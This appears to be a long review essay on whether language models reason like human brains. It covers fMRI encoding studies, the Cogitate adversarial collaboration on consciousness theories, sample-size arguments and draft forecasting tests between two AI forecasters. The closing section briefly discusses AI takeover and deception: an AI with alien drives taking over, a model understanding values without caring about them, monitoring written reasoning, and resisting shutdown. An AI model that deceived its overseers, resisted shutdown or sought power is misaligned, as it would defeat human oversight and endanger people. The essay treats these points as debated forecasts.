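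Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used brain scans of ten adults judging the conclusions of 70 short arguments. Some arguments were about categories (if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink?) and others were about order (if Ned is slower than Max and Max is slower than Sam, is Sam slower than Ned?). The invented words and names made it hard to answer from general knowledge. Ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters got between 71 and 97 per cent of the same problems right, while the people averaged 86 per cent.

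In each model, the researchers selected the units that responded more when the model judged a conclusion than when it only read the premises. They used an encoding model to predict activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction. Across all 70 problems, the models scored about 76 per cent of the noise ceiling on average. When the researchers analysed each type of problem separately, the score fell to about 27 per cent.

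The drop suggests that much of the higher score came from telling category problems apart from order problems. The two types differ in wording and in what people have to do, and both brain and model activity partly distinguish them. A regression can therefore do well on the mixed set by predicting the typical brain response to each type, even if it captures nothing about how a person solves a particular problem. The lower score is the better measure of shared reasoning. Xiao and colleagues, like d'Ascoli and colleagues, wrongly describe correlations as shares of the explainable variance. The correct shares are about 58 per cent and 7 per cent.

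Within each type, trained models still scored significantly higher than untrained ones, so some similarity remains. But the scores were lowest in the multiple-demand regions, which are a likely place to find the general component on the single-algorithm view. Ruthenis and Cannell should both expect low scores there for models that lack the brain's components for planning and search. The problems were not a strong test of either view, since people usually answered within one to three seconds and the arguments had familiar forms, even though the words were new.

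A match between a model and the brain could have an unexpected cause. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, reports that text-only models predicted activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and when her group removed information about word length from the models, the match disappeared. She says her group noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Neuroscientists understand reasoning regions much less well, so a similar problem there would be easier to miss.

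### Training models with brain recordings

Xiao and colleagues also tried to improve the models' reasoning with the brain data. For each layer, they fitted a regression W from the model's activity x to a person's brain activity y. They then calculated which change in x would make the predicted brain activity more like the recorded activity:

direction = Wᵀ∇S(Wx, y)

S measures similarity, and ∇S shows how S changes as the prediction Wx changes. The researchers pushed the model's activity in this direction on problems the model got wrong and the person got right. In six models, this corrected every wrong answer. Pushes within the same limits but based on random signals were significantly less successful.

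The test's design made a success rate of 100 per cent easier to reach. Every answer was either "true" or "false", so any push that changed a wrong answer also corrected it. The researchers checked the answer every five steps and stopped once it was right. They also combined the successes from ten people's recordings, so each problem had several chances of being solved. The comparison with random signals is more informative, because it shows that directions from the brain data worked better than chance. The average of the successful directions also improved the performance of four of the six models on new problems.

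Fine-tuning is a harder test because the model must then solve new problems without any brain data. The researchers trained ten models either on correct answers alone or on correct answers plus similarity to brain activity. Adding the brain data raised accuracy by 2.2 per cent on average. The gain of up to 13 per cent reported in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the best of five runs under each method, for one model and one type of logic problem.

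The small average gain could come from useful information about logic in the recordings, or a second training target might simply keep a model from fitting 70 problems too closely. The recordings worked better than a target built from the correct answers, which favours the first explanation. But neither explanation requires the model to solve problems as the volunteers did, so the result is better evidence that brain data can help train a model to reason than that models and people reason alike.

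### Specialised models and specialised regions

Most studies compare one general-purpose model with every part of the brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six "experts" from each of three models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract material. They did this either by prompting the model or by fine-tuning it on suitable text. They checked whether each expert was the best predictor of activity in the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to its specialty.

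For each region, they ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity inside it relative to the rest of the brain. A randomly chosen expert would have an average rank of 3.5, so their main score was

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching expert

The three datasets came from 3 people listening to podcasts, 49 listening to *The Little Prince* and 10 reading short passages. The analysis of the passages used five brain networks, so the average rank expected by chance was 3. The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The highest score was 1.56, which means the matching experts ranked about second on average.

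As controls, some models were prompted to be experts in topics such as zebra stripes, and others were fine-tuned on pirate English or similar style changes. The style changes made the models differ from one another nearly four times as much as the real specialties did, but those differences did not correspond to the brain regions in the same way.

The effect is consistent but tiny. Over all 62 people, a matching expert's correlation with activity in its region was about 0.001 higher than that of the other experts. Specialisation barely changed the whole-brain average score, which may be why earlier studies that used such averages found no benefit from instruction tuning. Since a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning, the relevant features must already have been in the models. These results modestly support the shared-representations view beyond language regions. They are weak evidence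 about problem-solving, because the participants weren't solving problems in the scanner. The reasoning expert may have been better at representing parts of a story that describe reasoning.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they think as people do, their internal activity while they write should match the brain activity of a person working on the same task. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) includes a preliminary test with people who played games in a scanner. Activity from the end of the model's written reasoning correlated with brain activity at 0.012, compared with 0.031 for its final answer. Models that were prompted about the game but wrote out no reasoning reached about 0.047.

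The written reasoning may have scored poorly because it varied in length or because of where in the text the researchers took their measurements. But a second study of people playing games had a similar result. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, a forum post about that study, reports that models solved far fewer games without reasoning, but the best-performing model still predicted brain activity nearly as well. If the post is accurate, the model matched brain activity mostly because of how it represented the current state of the game, and planning the next move added little.

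*Far from the Shallow* reports that when people listen or read, ordinary model activity predicts their brain activity mainly through shallow features of language. After separating these out, the researchers found a signal related to reasoning that peaked after about 350 to 400 milliseconds, later than the signals for words, grammar and meaning. fMRI is too slow to show this order, so researchers using it could easily attribute to reasoning a match that came from the words.

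### Matching people's choices and effort

Some researchers compare models with human behaviour and treat brain activity as an additional check. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama model on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur could predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. Its internal activity also became more similar to human brain activity, although its training included no brain recordings.

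That second result makes it harder to dismiss Centaur as a mere imitator. But Centaur was trained to predict what people choose, including their mistakes, so its success doesn't show that ordinary language models reason like people. It also doesn't show that Centaur reaches its predictions in the way people reach their choices.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared effort by measuring how much text reasoning models wrote before answering and how long people took to solve the same problems. The models wrote more on problems that took people longer, even though developers train these models to reach correct answers, not to match human solving times.

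Matching effort is still different from matching mechanism, because different methods can find the same problems hard. Suppose a woman multiplies numbers by the school method and a machine does it by repeated addition, adding the top number once for each unit of every digit in the bottom number. Leaving aside carrying and the final addition, the steps are:

| Problem | School method (single-digit products) | Repeated addition (single-digit additions) |
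|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 55 × 55 | 4 | 20 |
| 555 × 555 | 9 | 45 |
| 111 × 111 | 9 | 9 |

On the first three problems, the woman's and the machine's efforts correlate perfectly, although the machine never multiplies. The last problem takes the woman as many steps as 555 × 555, but it takes the machine only a fifth as many. To learn about mechanism from solving times, researchers would have to choose problems on which the proposed methods would require different amounts of effort.

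### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers can also compare models with brains by looking at how information moves between their parts. According to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness, the brain has many specialised processes and a shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like structure inside a language model.

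A workspace would be relevant to Ruthenis's view because a general-purpose component would need to draw on many specialised skills and pass its results back to them. But the comparison is structural and involves no brain recordings, so it can't show that the model's activity resembles a person's. A workspace could also share information without working out new methods, so a controller that only chooses among learned habits, like the one Cannell describes, could use one. Disabling the structure would be more informative. If the model then failed on unfamiliar problems but could still solve practised ones of equal difficulty, the structure would look much more like the component Ruthenis thinks language models lack.

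## Writing a test that both sides accept in advance

Global workspace theory has already undergone the kind of test the commenter suggested to Ruthenis in 2023. Its supporters and those of a rival theory of consciousness agreed in advance on what brain recordings should show, and neutral researchers collected the data. Neither theory is about general intelligence, but the project shows how hard it is to write such an agreement and how people react when a prediction fails.

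Psychologists call a test that both sides accept in advance an *adversarial collaboration*. Consciousness researchers had good reason to try one, because a study cited by Mudrik (2025) showed that an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of its results.

### How the Cogitate project turned theories into predictions

The project, called Cogitate, grew out of a 2018 meeting in Seattle and compared two theories. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, places the brain's shared workspace in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to GNWT, information becomes conscious when it sets off a burst of activity there, which supporters call *ignition*. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, identifies consciousness with a network's power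 to influence itself. Its supporters expect the network responsible to be mainly at the back of the brain.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that each theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly. They tested bridging assumptions, which are claims about where and when the brain carries out the proposed process. They also warned that theorists could respond to a bad result by changing the proposed location and keeping the core.

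The theorists had to sign a statement that the experiments could test their predictions. Rony Hirschhorn, who worked on the project, said on the podcast *Brain Inspired* (Middlebrooks, 2025) that more theories were involved at first, but supporters who didn't think the design could test theirs opted out at this stage. Her colleague Alex Lepauvre said that even after the signing, the team kept finding details that nobody had specified and had to go back to the theorists. Some of the expected conflicts also disappeared, because both theories could be right on some questions.

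The team tested 256 people, 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. Everyone saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and from one of three angles. In each block, participants looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that example, letters were irrelevant to the task but people still saw them clearly, so the researchers could separate seeing something from having to use it.

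Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the recordings. For fMRI and MEG, they developed the analysis on a third of the data, registered it publicly, and then ran it on the other two thirds.

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex, even for details the task doesn't require | Best at the back of the brain, with no gain from adding prefrontal activity | The category was decodable in both places; the viewing angle was reliably decodable only at the back; adding prefrontal activity didn't help |
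| What happens while an image stays on screen? | Brief prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it vanishes | Sustained activity at the back of the brain for as long as the person sees it | Some sites at the back stayed active; the prefrontal cortex responded when the image appeared but not when it vanished |
| Which regions synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex with regions specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas with those same regions, throughout | The registered measure supported neither |

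### Which predictions failed

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of activity at both the start and the end of an image. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, since prefrontal sites responded strongly when the same images appeared, and visual areas responded when they vanished. The viewing angle was also a problem for GNWT. From the prefrontal electrodes, researchers could tell faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, but they could not tell which way a face was pointing.

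IIT failed most clearly on synchrony, which it predicted would last as long as the image did. The evidence for this failure is limited, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT met the agreed criterion on duration, but that criterion required information about only one feature of the image to last. Information about viewing angle faded after half a second, although the person could still see the angle.

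The third result depended on the choice of measure. The registered measure compared the phase of brain rhythms in different regions. When Ferrante and colleagues instead used a measure based on the strength of activity, they found links between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised regions at about the time GNWT predicted. If the agreement had not specified the measure, GNWT's supporters and critics could each have cited the result that suited them. The researchers gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

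### How supporters and critics responded

Tononi and two fellow supporters of IIT said the results supported their central claim, that regions at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to the shortage of electrodes, or to having predicted the wrong range of frequencies. They also pointed out that the analysis had departed from the registered plan by including electrodes that were not active the whole time the image was shown. The objection is reasonable, and it shows that even a small departure from the plan gives the losing side a reason to dispute the result.

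Supporters of GNWT replied in *GNW theoretical framework* that the first burst of prefrontal activity counted as a success, since it occurred even for irrelevant images. They added that an experiment with only clearly visible images could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. In lectures the following year, Dehaene (2026) still presented evidence from monkeys that the prefrontal cortex encodes whatever the animal is conscious of.

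*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), the published plan, left some doubt about whether GNWT requires a burst when an image vanishes. One passage explained why the theory expects that burst, but the section on planned analyses said that GNWT predicts a burst when the image appears and "possibly also" when it vanishes. The results paper treated the second burst as a requirement.

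Outside critics doubted that the experiment had tested either theory. Zimmer (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and thought the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Another signatory, Joel Snyder, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues accept that theories share some of the predictions, so a successful prediction gives little evidence about which theory is right, though a failed one can count against several at once.

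*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in animals, where researchers can record more densely from the areas that the human electrodes mostly missed.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Cogitate's researchers agreed on one main analysis. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, showed what can happen without such an agreement. The researchers gave 70 teams the same fMRI recordings and asked each to test nine hypotheses with its usual methods. The recordings, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study*, came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles in which they could win or lose money. For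 each hypothesis, a team reported whether a particular brain region showed a significant effect.

No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. On one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams answered yes, and on three others only about 6 per cent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent answered yes, so a reader's impression of the evidence would have depended on which team's paper they read. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

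The teams' maps of brain activity differed less than their conclusions. Most of the maps were similar, and combining them across teams produced a clear consensus about several regions. Much of the variation came from how teams turned a map into a yes-or-no answer, such as how they corrected for testing many voxels or where they drew a region's border. A forecasting question also needs a yes-or-no answer, so the two sides could disagree about the result for the same reasons unless they agree on these choices in advance.

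Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran prediction markets, in which researchers traded on what share of teams would report each effect. The traders expected far more positive findings than the teams reported. Even traders who had analysed the data themselves were too optimistic, though they ranked the hypotheses well. Markets have done better at forecasting whether published findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings and found that the markets were right about 73 per cent of the time. Neuroscientists may be useful judges of which effects are most likely to appear in a scan, but the probabilities they give for a positive result should probably be lowered.

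### How many people to scan

The number of volunteers a test needs depends on whether the question is about differences between people or about activity within each person. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people to relate differences between people in brain structure and activity to differences in traits such as cognitive ability. Even the strongest 1 per cent of these associations had correlations only a little above 0.06.

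To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 0.05 threshold, a study needs roughly

n ≈ (2.8 / r)² + 3

people. For a correlation of 0.3, that is about 90 people. For 0.06, it is about 2,200, and if the researchers test 85 brain regions and correct for doing so, it is about 5,100. Small studies also exaggerate what they find. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so any study of that size that "discovered" a true correlation of 0.06 would overstate it more than sixfold.

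In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that methods combining signals from the whole brain can need far fewer people. This helps more with predicting ability than with finding out which region matters.

The cross-task test measures whether two patterns in the same person's brain are alike, so each volunteer provides a separate result and researchers don't need to compare people with each other. More scanning makes each result more precise, which is why Antonello and colleagues could learn a good deal from three people scanned 20 times. Additional volunteers show how common the result is. The human–model test works in much the same way, since researchers fit a regression to each person's data. But Ruthenis would need a sample in the thousands to show that people with a stronger general component have higher IQs.

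### Two draft questions

The drafts below are attempts to write the two tests as questions a judge could answer. All the numbers in them, including the probabilities, are illustrative, because neither Ruthenis nor Cannell has given any.

| | Cross-task test | Human–model test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the activity that distinguishes new problems from practised ones look alike in algebra and journey planning? | Does a newer language model predict brain activity during unfamiliar reasoning better than a model from 2023 does? |
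| Volunteers | 20 adults, six sessions each | 10 adults, ten sessions each |
| Tasks | New and practised problems in each subject, matched for solving time and accuracy | 200 new and 200 practised problems, matched in the same way and presented in words |
| Regions | The 27 multiple-demand regions mapped by Assem and colleagues | The same regions |
| Measure | Correlation between the two new-minus-practised patterns, corrected for reliability | What each model adds to the prediction for new problems, as a share of what other volunteers' brains add |
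| Answer is yes if | The median over volunteers is at least 0.40 | The newer model's median share is at least 0.20 higher |
| Controls | Separate runs, random order, and removal of each person's response to difficulty | Text length, word meaning, problem type and solving time; 100 features per model; whole families of problems held out |
| No answer if | Solving time or accuracy differs by more than 5 per cent, or the median reliability is below 0.30 | Other volunteers' brains add less than 1 per cent of the variance, or neither model predicts activity on practised problems |
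| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | Three neuroscientists, one chosen by each side and one by both | The same panel |
| Probability of yes, single-algorithm side | 75% | 20% |
| Probability of yes, learned-circuits side | 35% | 60% |

In the cross-task test, volunteers would spend two weeks practising certain rules before the first scan. Practised problems would use one of these rules but take many steps. New problems would require the volunteer to work out an unpractised rule, then take only a few steps. Both kinds would look the same on screen and need the same button presses, so subtracting the brain activity for one kind from that for the other should remove most of the activity involved in seeing and responding.

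To calculate the score, a researcher would split each person's scans into halves, then compare the algebra and journey-planning patterns using the noise correction that Feather and colleagues apply when comparing two people.

Suppose the patterns for the two subjects correlate at 0.21, the two algebra halves correlate at 0.36, and the two journey halves correlate at 0.49. The corrected similarity is 0.21 / √(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.50, which is above the threshold even though the uncorrected correlation of 0.21 looks low.

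The human–model test can't use the usual noise ceiling, which requires repetition, because a problem stops being unfamiliar once someone has solved it. The draft therefore uses other volunteers as the standard:

share = (R² with controls and model − R² with controls) / (R² with controls and other people − R² with controls)

If other volunteers' brain data explain an extra 5 per cent of the variance, the 2023 model an extra 1 per cent and the newer model an extra 2.5 per cent, the models' shares of the volunteers' figure are 0.20 and 0.50. The newer model's share is 0.30 higher, so the answer is yes.

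The two sides would name two models with public weights when they signed the agreement. They would also agree in advance on which part of a model's written reasoning to compare with the scan, since using the last word could give a different score from averaging over a page.

### How the drafts could fail

**Difficulty could drive the overlap.** Two problems may take equally long, but someone following a known rule is seldom in doubt about what to do next. The multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of effort, so doubt alone might produce a similar pattern in algebra and journey planning. The draft tries to prevent this by measuring how each person's brain responds to hard and easy versions of practised problems, then removing that pattern from the comparison. But if Ruthenis's general component is also more active on harder problems, the correction would remove part of the signal he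 predicts. He would have to accept it before seeing the data, and the researchers should report the score with and without it.

A threshold also fails to separate the two sides if both expect the result to pass it. In the study of 12 intelligence-test tasks, even the least similar pair had an overlap score of 0.7. If the question had been only whether the overlap would exceed 0.5, Ruthenis and Cannell could both have said yes with near certainty. The two sides can avoid this by each giving a range of expected scores before they choose the threshold. If one side's middle estimate is 0.55 and the other's is 0.25, a threshold of 0.40 divides them. If both middle estimates are about 0.40, the test is not worth running in that form.

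**A theory's author might deny that the prediction follows from the theory.** Ruthenis has never said that the general component sits in the multiple-demand network, and after a low score he could fairly say it is somewhere else. On the human–model test, he could respond to a rise by saying the newer model has acquired a general component, so he would need to state beforehand whether it has one. A signed agreement helps only up to a point, as Cogitate showed, because a theorist can honour it and still say the experiment missed the theory's core. Each author should also write down which assumption they would give up first if the prediction failed, and how much confidence they would then lose in the theory.

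Some authors may reasonably decline to take part. Byrnes and Pope might decline the cross-task test, for example, because their theories predict little about it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on another adversarial collaboration, notes that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about an experiment designed for a rival theory, and that its supporters may then have little confidence in the prediction. They could express this by giving a probability near 50 per cent. If an author refuses to sign, a test of someone else's reconstruction of the theory is evidence only about the reconstruction.

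The answer could depend on how the data are analysed, so the two sides could register the complete computer code in advance, after trying it on simulated scans and a few pilot volunteers. They could also have five teams analyse the data independently and accept an answer only if at least four agree. Suppose each team has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the majority answer, roughly the average in the 70-team study. If the teams' choices were independent, at least four would agree about 74 per cent of the time, so about one test in four would end without an answer. Using the registered code for the main result and the five teams as a check would leave fewer tests without an answer.

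*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an alternative to a single yes-or-no test. Each theory's leaders register their predictions, and researchers then compare how well the theories account for the results of several experiments. This uses more of the data than a threshold does, but each side has to make much more detailed numerical predictions.

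### Whether the exercise is worth the trouble

Ruthenis doubted that such exchanges settle anything, citing the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. He called its failure to resolve their disagreement foundational to the field, and thought public argument was useful mainly for showing readers what each side believes. He also thought he lacked easier predictions because of the nature of the subject, and that discussion would not change this.

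Cogitate mostly supports his view about changing minds, since the leading theorists still defend their theories. Oscar Ferrante told Middlebrooks that people rarely, if ever, change their minds even after an adversarial collaboration, and that one project was never going to be enough. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* also points out that each such project takes years and a great deal of money, covers only a few of more than two dozen theories, and may not eliminate any of them because theorists can revise their theories.

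But the people who most need persuading may be outsiders rather than the theorists. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not part of the project, told Zimmer that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Someone with no stake in GNWT can now see that the expected second burst was missing and judge the explanations. Before Cogitate, Hirschhorn said, researchers mostly ran an experiment first and then interpreted it as support for a theory. Ruthenis would rather look for evidence than argue about what would count, but without prior agreement on what counts, it is easy to interpret evidence as support for a theory.

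Setting a deadline can also lead someone to concede publicly. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Scientific American reports that Koch conceded in 2023. The bet settled a forecast about progress but not whether IIT is correct, and Koch still supports the theory.

Ruthenis and Cannell could also start with a cheaper step than Cogitate did, by each filling in the last two rows of the table before anyone books a scanner. If their probabilities were nearly the same, they would learn in an afternoon that the scans would be a poor way to choose between their theories.

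## Which AI forecasts the results would favour

If Ruthenis and Cannell gave clearly different probabilities, a scan could change how much an onlooker trusts each man's theory of human intelligence. Most people in the debate care about these theories for their implications for AI. Three forecasts are in dispute: whether systems descended from language models can reach general intelligence without a new core algorithm, whether ability would jump at that point, and whether AI systems will have concepts human-like enough to make alignment easier.

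### How far a scan can move a forecast

Suppose the onlooker starts out thinking the single-algorithm view and its rival equally likely. The scan then gives a result that had a 90 per cent chance under the single-algorithm view and a 30 per cent chance under the rival. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

1 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 amount to a belief of 75 per cent.

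This takes the bridging assumption for granted. Suppose instead that the assumption has only an even chance of holding, and that if it fails, the result has a 60 per cent chance whichever view is true. Then

P(result | single-algorithm view) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

P(result | rival view) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

The ratio falls to about 1.67, and the onlooker's belief rises only to 62.5 per cent.

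The scan bears less directly on the forecast about AI than on the single-algorithm view. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that language models need a new core algorithm if that view is true, and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. If the scan raises the onlooker's probability for the view from 50 to 62.5 per cent, their probability for the forecast should rise only from 60 to 65 per cent (0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65).

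For comparison, the commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* who treated the steerability of language models as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 2 to 1 would move from even odds to 60 or 67 per cent. A scan with a doubtful bridging assumption is therefore about as informative on its question as he thought existing models were on the need for dangerous goal-seeking. He also recommended updating continually, by small amounts at first and by more as systems come to resemble AGI. He counted AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as slightly bad news and GPT-2 as slightly good news. Under this approach, each major model provides new evidence without a brain scan.

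The table applies the same reasoning to the disputed forecasts. The ratios in the first three rows come from the illustrative probabilities in the draft tests, and those in the last two rows are equally rough.

| Forecast | Brain result | What it favours | Likelihood ratio | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models need a new core algorithm | A newer model matches unfamiliar reasoning no better than a 2023 model | Single-algorithm view | 2 to 1 | The newer model solves the problems by other means |
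| Language models need a new core algorithm | The newer model matches clearly better | Learned-circuits view | 3 to 1 | The newer model has gained a general component |
| Language models need a new core algorithm | New problems share a pattern across subjects in people | Single-algorithm view of people | 2.1 to 1 | The pattern reflects doubt or effort |
| Ability will jump | The same shared pattern | A jump, slightly | 1.2 to 1 at most | People build up the shared component gradually |
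| Human-like concepts will make alignment easier | The match on concepts such as harm and honesty survives every control | Shared concepts | 3 to 1 | The model understands the concepts but pursues something else |

### Whether language models need a new core algorithm

The human–model test is the more relevant one here, but both of its possible results leave room for argument.

If the match improved, the two sides could disagree about whether the newer model was still a language model. In *A Bear Case*, a post from March 2025, Ruthenis says the approach that leads to AGI might be a slight tweak to the language-model architecture, or something completely new that combines neural networks with symbolic rules. Cannell expects developers to add the missing planning components to networks much like today's. If a company added a planning component and the result was an AGI, each man could say he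 had predicted it. They would need to agree beforehand on which changes count as a new core algorithm.

If the match didn't improve, models might still be solving the problems in a different way from humans. Ruthenis has said much the same. In September 2025, he commented under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had been using them for mathematical research and coding, and had found less understanding than he expected. He still gave about a 20 per cent chance that they would transform or destroy the world.

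To explain how both could be true, Ruthenis described an infinite flowchart that lists what a general intelligence would do after every possible sequence of observations. A powerful enough computer running the flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence without working anything out. A smaller flowchart would only approximate this behaviour, and would quickly become less accurate as it shrank. Ruthenis thinks language models are approximations of this kind. He also compared them to Cyc, a project that tried to reach general intelligence by having experts enter rules of thumb by hand, and which grew to 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million.

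A persistently low match would therefore support his claim about how models are built, but it would not show what they can do. He says that depends on how much computing power developers can afford. He expects the growth in computing to run out first, a prediction that brain scans cannot test.

### Whether progress would jump

Ruthenis gives two reasons to expect a jump. The first is that general intelligence is all or nothing. The second is an "agency overhang", meaning that existing models have a great deal of knowledge and skill but can't use it to pursue a long-term goal, so whoever supplies the missing ability will make all of it usable at once. He accepts that culture gave humans much of their power, but he thinks an AGI could skip the centuries people needed to build it up, because models already learn from human culture.

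One participant in the thread agreed that there was an overhang, because developers had put little work into models' memory and planning, but he expected a less abrupt jump, since an agent would probably work somewhat before it worked well. Another asked whether the many attempts to turn language models into agents would use up the overhang. If so, each improvement in agents would reduce the jump that a later discovery could cause. Cannell's forecast of smooth progress follows the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted that AGI would arrive around 2028.

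Brain scans can contribute very little to forecasting whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually. If algebra and journey planning shared a pattern of brain activity, that would slightly favour a sudden jump, because developers could add one component more suddenly than hundreds of separate circuits. But the adults in the scanner have already learned whatever they use, and the scan doesn't show whether that took a month or twenty years. Scanning the same children repeatedly would help with that, although AI needn't develop as children do. Even a generous likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1 in favour of a jump would raise its probability from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent.

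Measuring what successive AI systems can do tests more directly whether progress is smooth. It is still a weak test of Ruthenis's claim, because he expects the jump only when a different design arrives. He also told Cannell that his case for danger doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, since an AI as capable as a human genius could probably kill off humanity without improving itself.

### Whether human-like concepts make alignment easier

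If models share human concepts, developers should be able to find more easily where a model represents what people want, a task that AI safety researchers call *ontology identification*.

Some researchers think brain similarity supports a more hopeful argument. They say that brain recordings and behaviour both suggest that models represent the concepts that matter for alignment much as people do. They add that training tends to build on concepts a model can already use easily, and that developers can make deception less likely, for example by monitoring a model's written reasoning. They conclude that training a model to behave well should produce one that follows human values as people understand them.

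Critics object to the first step because the fMRI studies mostly recorded people listening to stories and don't show that a model has a good concept of consent or cruelty. One critic said he would be interested if one system's activity could be reconstructed from the other's without losing any function, but encoding models fall far short of that. The person he was answering agreed that the studies were mainly examples of how to measure a match, but pointed to related work on emotion that is closer to the subject.

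Experiments that use a model to control brain activity provide somewhat stronger evidence. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used an encoding model based on GPT to choose new sentences that would raise or lower activity in people's language regions. The predictions held in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. But the sentences came from a large collection of existing text. If two features usually occur together in such text, a model that tracks one can predict activity in a brain region that tracks the other.

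The more serious objection is that a model could represent a value without being motivated by it. A skilled con artist, for example, understands trust very well. Comparing a model with brain recordings of people listening to a story about a betrayal may show whether it represents betrayal as they do, but not whether it would avoid betraying anyone.

Having the concept may still matter. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, compared AI training with natural selection. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but the animals had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't adopt it as a goal. Language models have something like human concepts of good and bad from the start, because they learn from human writing. This removes one obstacle, though training may still not turn those concepts into motives. Others argue that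 developers choose what to reward more directly than evolution did, so models should come to care about what is rewarded more reliably. Sceptics reply that selection works only while it continues, and a powerful AI could change both its circumstances and the pressures on it.

Carlsmith was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to humans. Carlsmith finds such drives plausible but doesn't think disaster follows from them. An image classifier may mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still work well enough on most new pictures. An AI might similarly have odd motives and still follow instructions, or refuse on principle to resist being shut down. For Carlsmith,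 the danger depends on whether the AI's behaviour goes wrong in situations where it could do catastrophic harm.

If Carlsmith is right, low brain similarity would be weaker evidence of danger than it seems. High similarity wouldn't be fully reassuring either. An audience member pointed out to him that two people with nearly identical values may agree about everyday choices but disagree sharply once they search hard for the best possible world. fMRI studies mostly use everyday material, so a good match in them is little evidence of agreement in those extreme cases. Carlsmith also noted that a human in an AI's position would be in a bizarre situation, and that many safety measures would be wrong to impose on a person. A model with a human-like character might react to those measures as a person would.

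Cannell and Ruthenis draw opposite conclusions from the idea that AGI could be human-like. Cannell says that if AGI is much like an uploaded human mind, developers only need to align it about as well as people are aligned. Ruthenis bases his fears about AGI on people, and points out that people have fought bitterly over small differences in values. A close match between a model and the brain's planning regions might therefore reassure Cannell but worry Ruthenis.

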